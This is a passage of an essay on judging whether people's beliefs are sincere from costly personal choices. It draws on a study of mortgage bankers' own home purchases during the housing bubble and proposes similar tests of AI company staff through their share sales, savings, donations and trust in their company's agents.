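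Many employees did sell. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic had arranged buybacks and staff sales worth billions of dollars while it was private, and that OpenAI had arranged even larger ones. These totals don't show whether a few people sold everything they could or many sold a little. Before Anthropic's listing, would-be buyers struggled to find willing sellers, which suggests confidence, but staff may also have been waiting for a higher price.

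Taxes, company rules and loyalty can also explain why people hold on to shares. The best evidence of sincere optimism would come from people who use their own money to buy more shares when they could easily invest elsewhere. Google and Nvidia added to their stakes in Anthropic during its listing, but they are also its suppliers and may have bought partly to secure a customer. A purchase by a pension fund that had no other business with Anthropic would be a better example.

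### Bankers who bought houses in a bubble

After American house prices crashed, many people suspected that bankers who turned mortgages into investments had seen the crash coming and carried on because the work paid well. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by checking what the bankers did with their own homes. A home was a large part of even a well-paid banker's wealth, so bankers who expected a crash had a strong reason not to buy another home, whatever their employers wanted them to say about the market.

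The researchers used the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference to find 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage investments. They used public records to follow the managers' home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they followed 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, which helps separate the effect of beliefs about housing from that of having more money to spend.

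They looked for four signs that the bankers knew about the bubble:

- They sold homes or moved to cheaper ones between 2004 and 2006.
- They avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones in those years.
- They made more money than the other groups compared with simply keeping the homes they owned in 2000.
- They bought cheaper homes relative to their income, because they expected their bonuses to end.

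For the first two signs, Cheng and colleagues calculated a yearly rate:

*Rate = number of transactions ÷ number of people who could have made one*

The denominator includes everyone who could have bought or sold, because a cautious person may do neither and a list of transactions would omit them. The table gives yearly rates per 100 homeowners.

| Transaction | Year | Bankers | Analysts | Lawyers |
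|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second or more expensive home | 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| | 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| | 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| | 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| | 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The bankers were no quicker to sell than the analysts, and they bought more. After the researchers adjusted for age and for owning several homes, the bankers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was wider in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply than in New York. The bankers' homes also performed worse as investments. During the crash, they sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

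Bonuses may still explain some of the buying. Among people who bought homes, bankers' average income rose by about 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. The data also don't show whether bankers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares. But people who knew a crash was coming would hardly have bought extra houses just because they could afford them.

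The results are good evidence that most of these bankers were sincere, but don't explain why they failed to see the danger. Their pay may have encouraged wishful thinking, or there may not have been enough information for anyone to identify the bubble. Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish between such reasons.

### A similar study of AI company staff

Researchers could apply the same method to how AI staff manage their own money. They could identify these staff from the names on published papers and compare them with engineers at other technology companies who have similar share grants. For share sales, the rate would be the number of shares each person sold divided by the number they were allowed to sell.

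Anthropic's rules on when shareholders can sell give researchers a series of dates to study. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the dates from a version of the prospectus published before the company enlarged the offering. Staff and some other shareholders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day, and about 1.6 billion in total over the first 76 days. Once staff have to use trading plans, researchers should record the date a seller made the plan rather than the date of the sale, because the seller may have learned a great deal in between. Employees' trades are mostly private, so the study would also need employees to volunteer their records, and those who sold just before bad news might not do so.

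Shares in an employer are a worse test than a house. Cheng and colleagues avoided using them because loyalty influences when people sell. Shares are also a poor test of whether someone fears extinction. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone and an 80% chance that her company will become immensely valuable. If everyone dies, cash will be as useless to her as shares, so whether she sells depends only on what she expects if people survive, and she may keep every share even if she is terrified of extinction.

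Savings are more informative in principle, because someone who expects to die soon has less reason to put money aside. But a 10% risk of extinction over ten years is only about 1% a year, which would hardly change a sensible person's pension contributions. Even a 50% risk over ten years is about 7% a year. People who expect AI to make everyone rich also have less reason to save, so low savings could reflect either extreme fear or extreme hope.

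Donations can show which problems people take seriously. An employee who gives half her shares to AI safety research this year probably thinks the danger is real and close. But tax relief, company matching and what their friends give also affect how much people give and when. Researchers should pay most attention to gifts that go beyond what the donor pledged before joining the company.

To test claims about a company's own products, researchers could check whether staff who call their company's AI agents safe let those agents use their personal bank accounts and home computers. This would be a closer parallel to the bankers' houses. Researchers would have to compare staff with similar technical skills, since an expert may know how to limit the damage from an agent's mistake.

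A company could also offer its staff a choice between $100,000 now and $120,000 in three years, with the later payment made only if an outside panel finds that the company's models have caused no serious incident. Ignoring interest, the second option is worth more to anyone who thinks the chance of avoiding an incident is above 83%. Taking the $100,000 would suggest that staff who publicly call the models safe are less confident than they say, though they might simply need the money now. The offer would give staff a reason to hide incidents, so the panel would need its own access to the company's records.

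### Sincere people can still be biased

A costly action is mainly evidence that someone's statement isn't strategic. People may also make sacrifices for motivated beliefs. For example, wishful thinking about housing could have led the bankers to lose money on their own homes.

Giving up money makes a financial motive less likely. If a researcher forfeits shares because she thinks her company's work is dangerous, the wish to protect those shares can't explain her belief. But a wish for her friends' approval or for an important role in history could still have influenced her. Someone who stays at an AI company for less pay than a rival offers may likewise be free of greed but still need to believe the work is good.

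Making a sacrifice can bias people's later judgments. Someone who gave up a fortune over a danger will not want to learn that the danger was small, and someone who turned down a chance to sell shares will not want to learn that the company is reckless. An investigator should therefore give more weight to what people wrote before the decision than to what they say afterwards. Former employees' estimates of the risk might keep rising after they resign, while equally worried colleagues who stayed see the same news and don't change their minds. One possible explanation is that the former employees need to justify their sacrifice, and another is that the colleagues want to justify staying.
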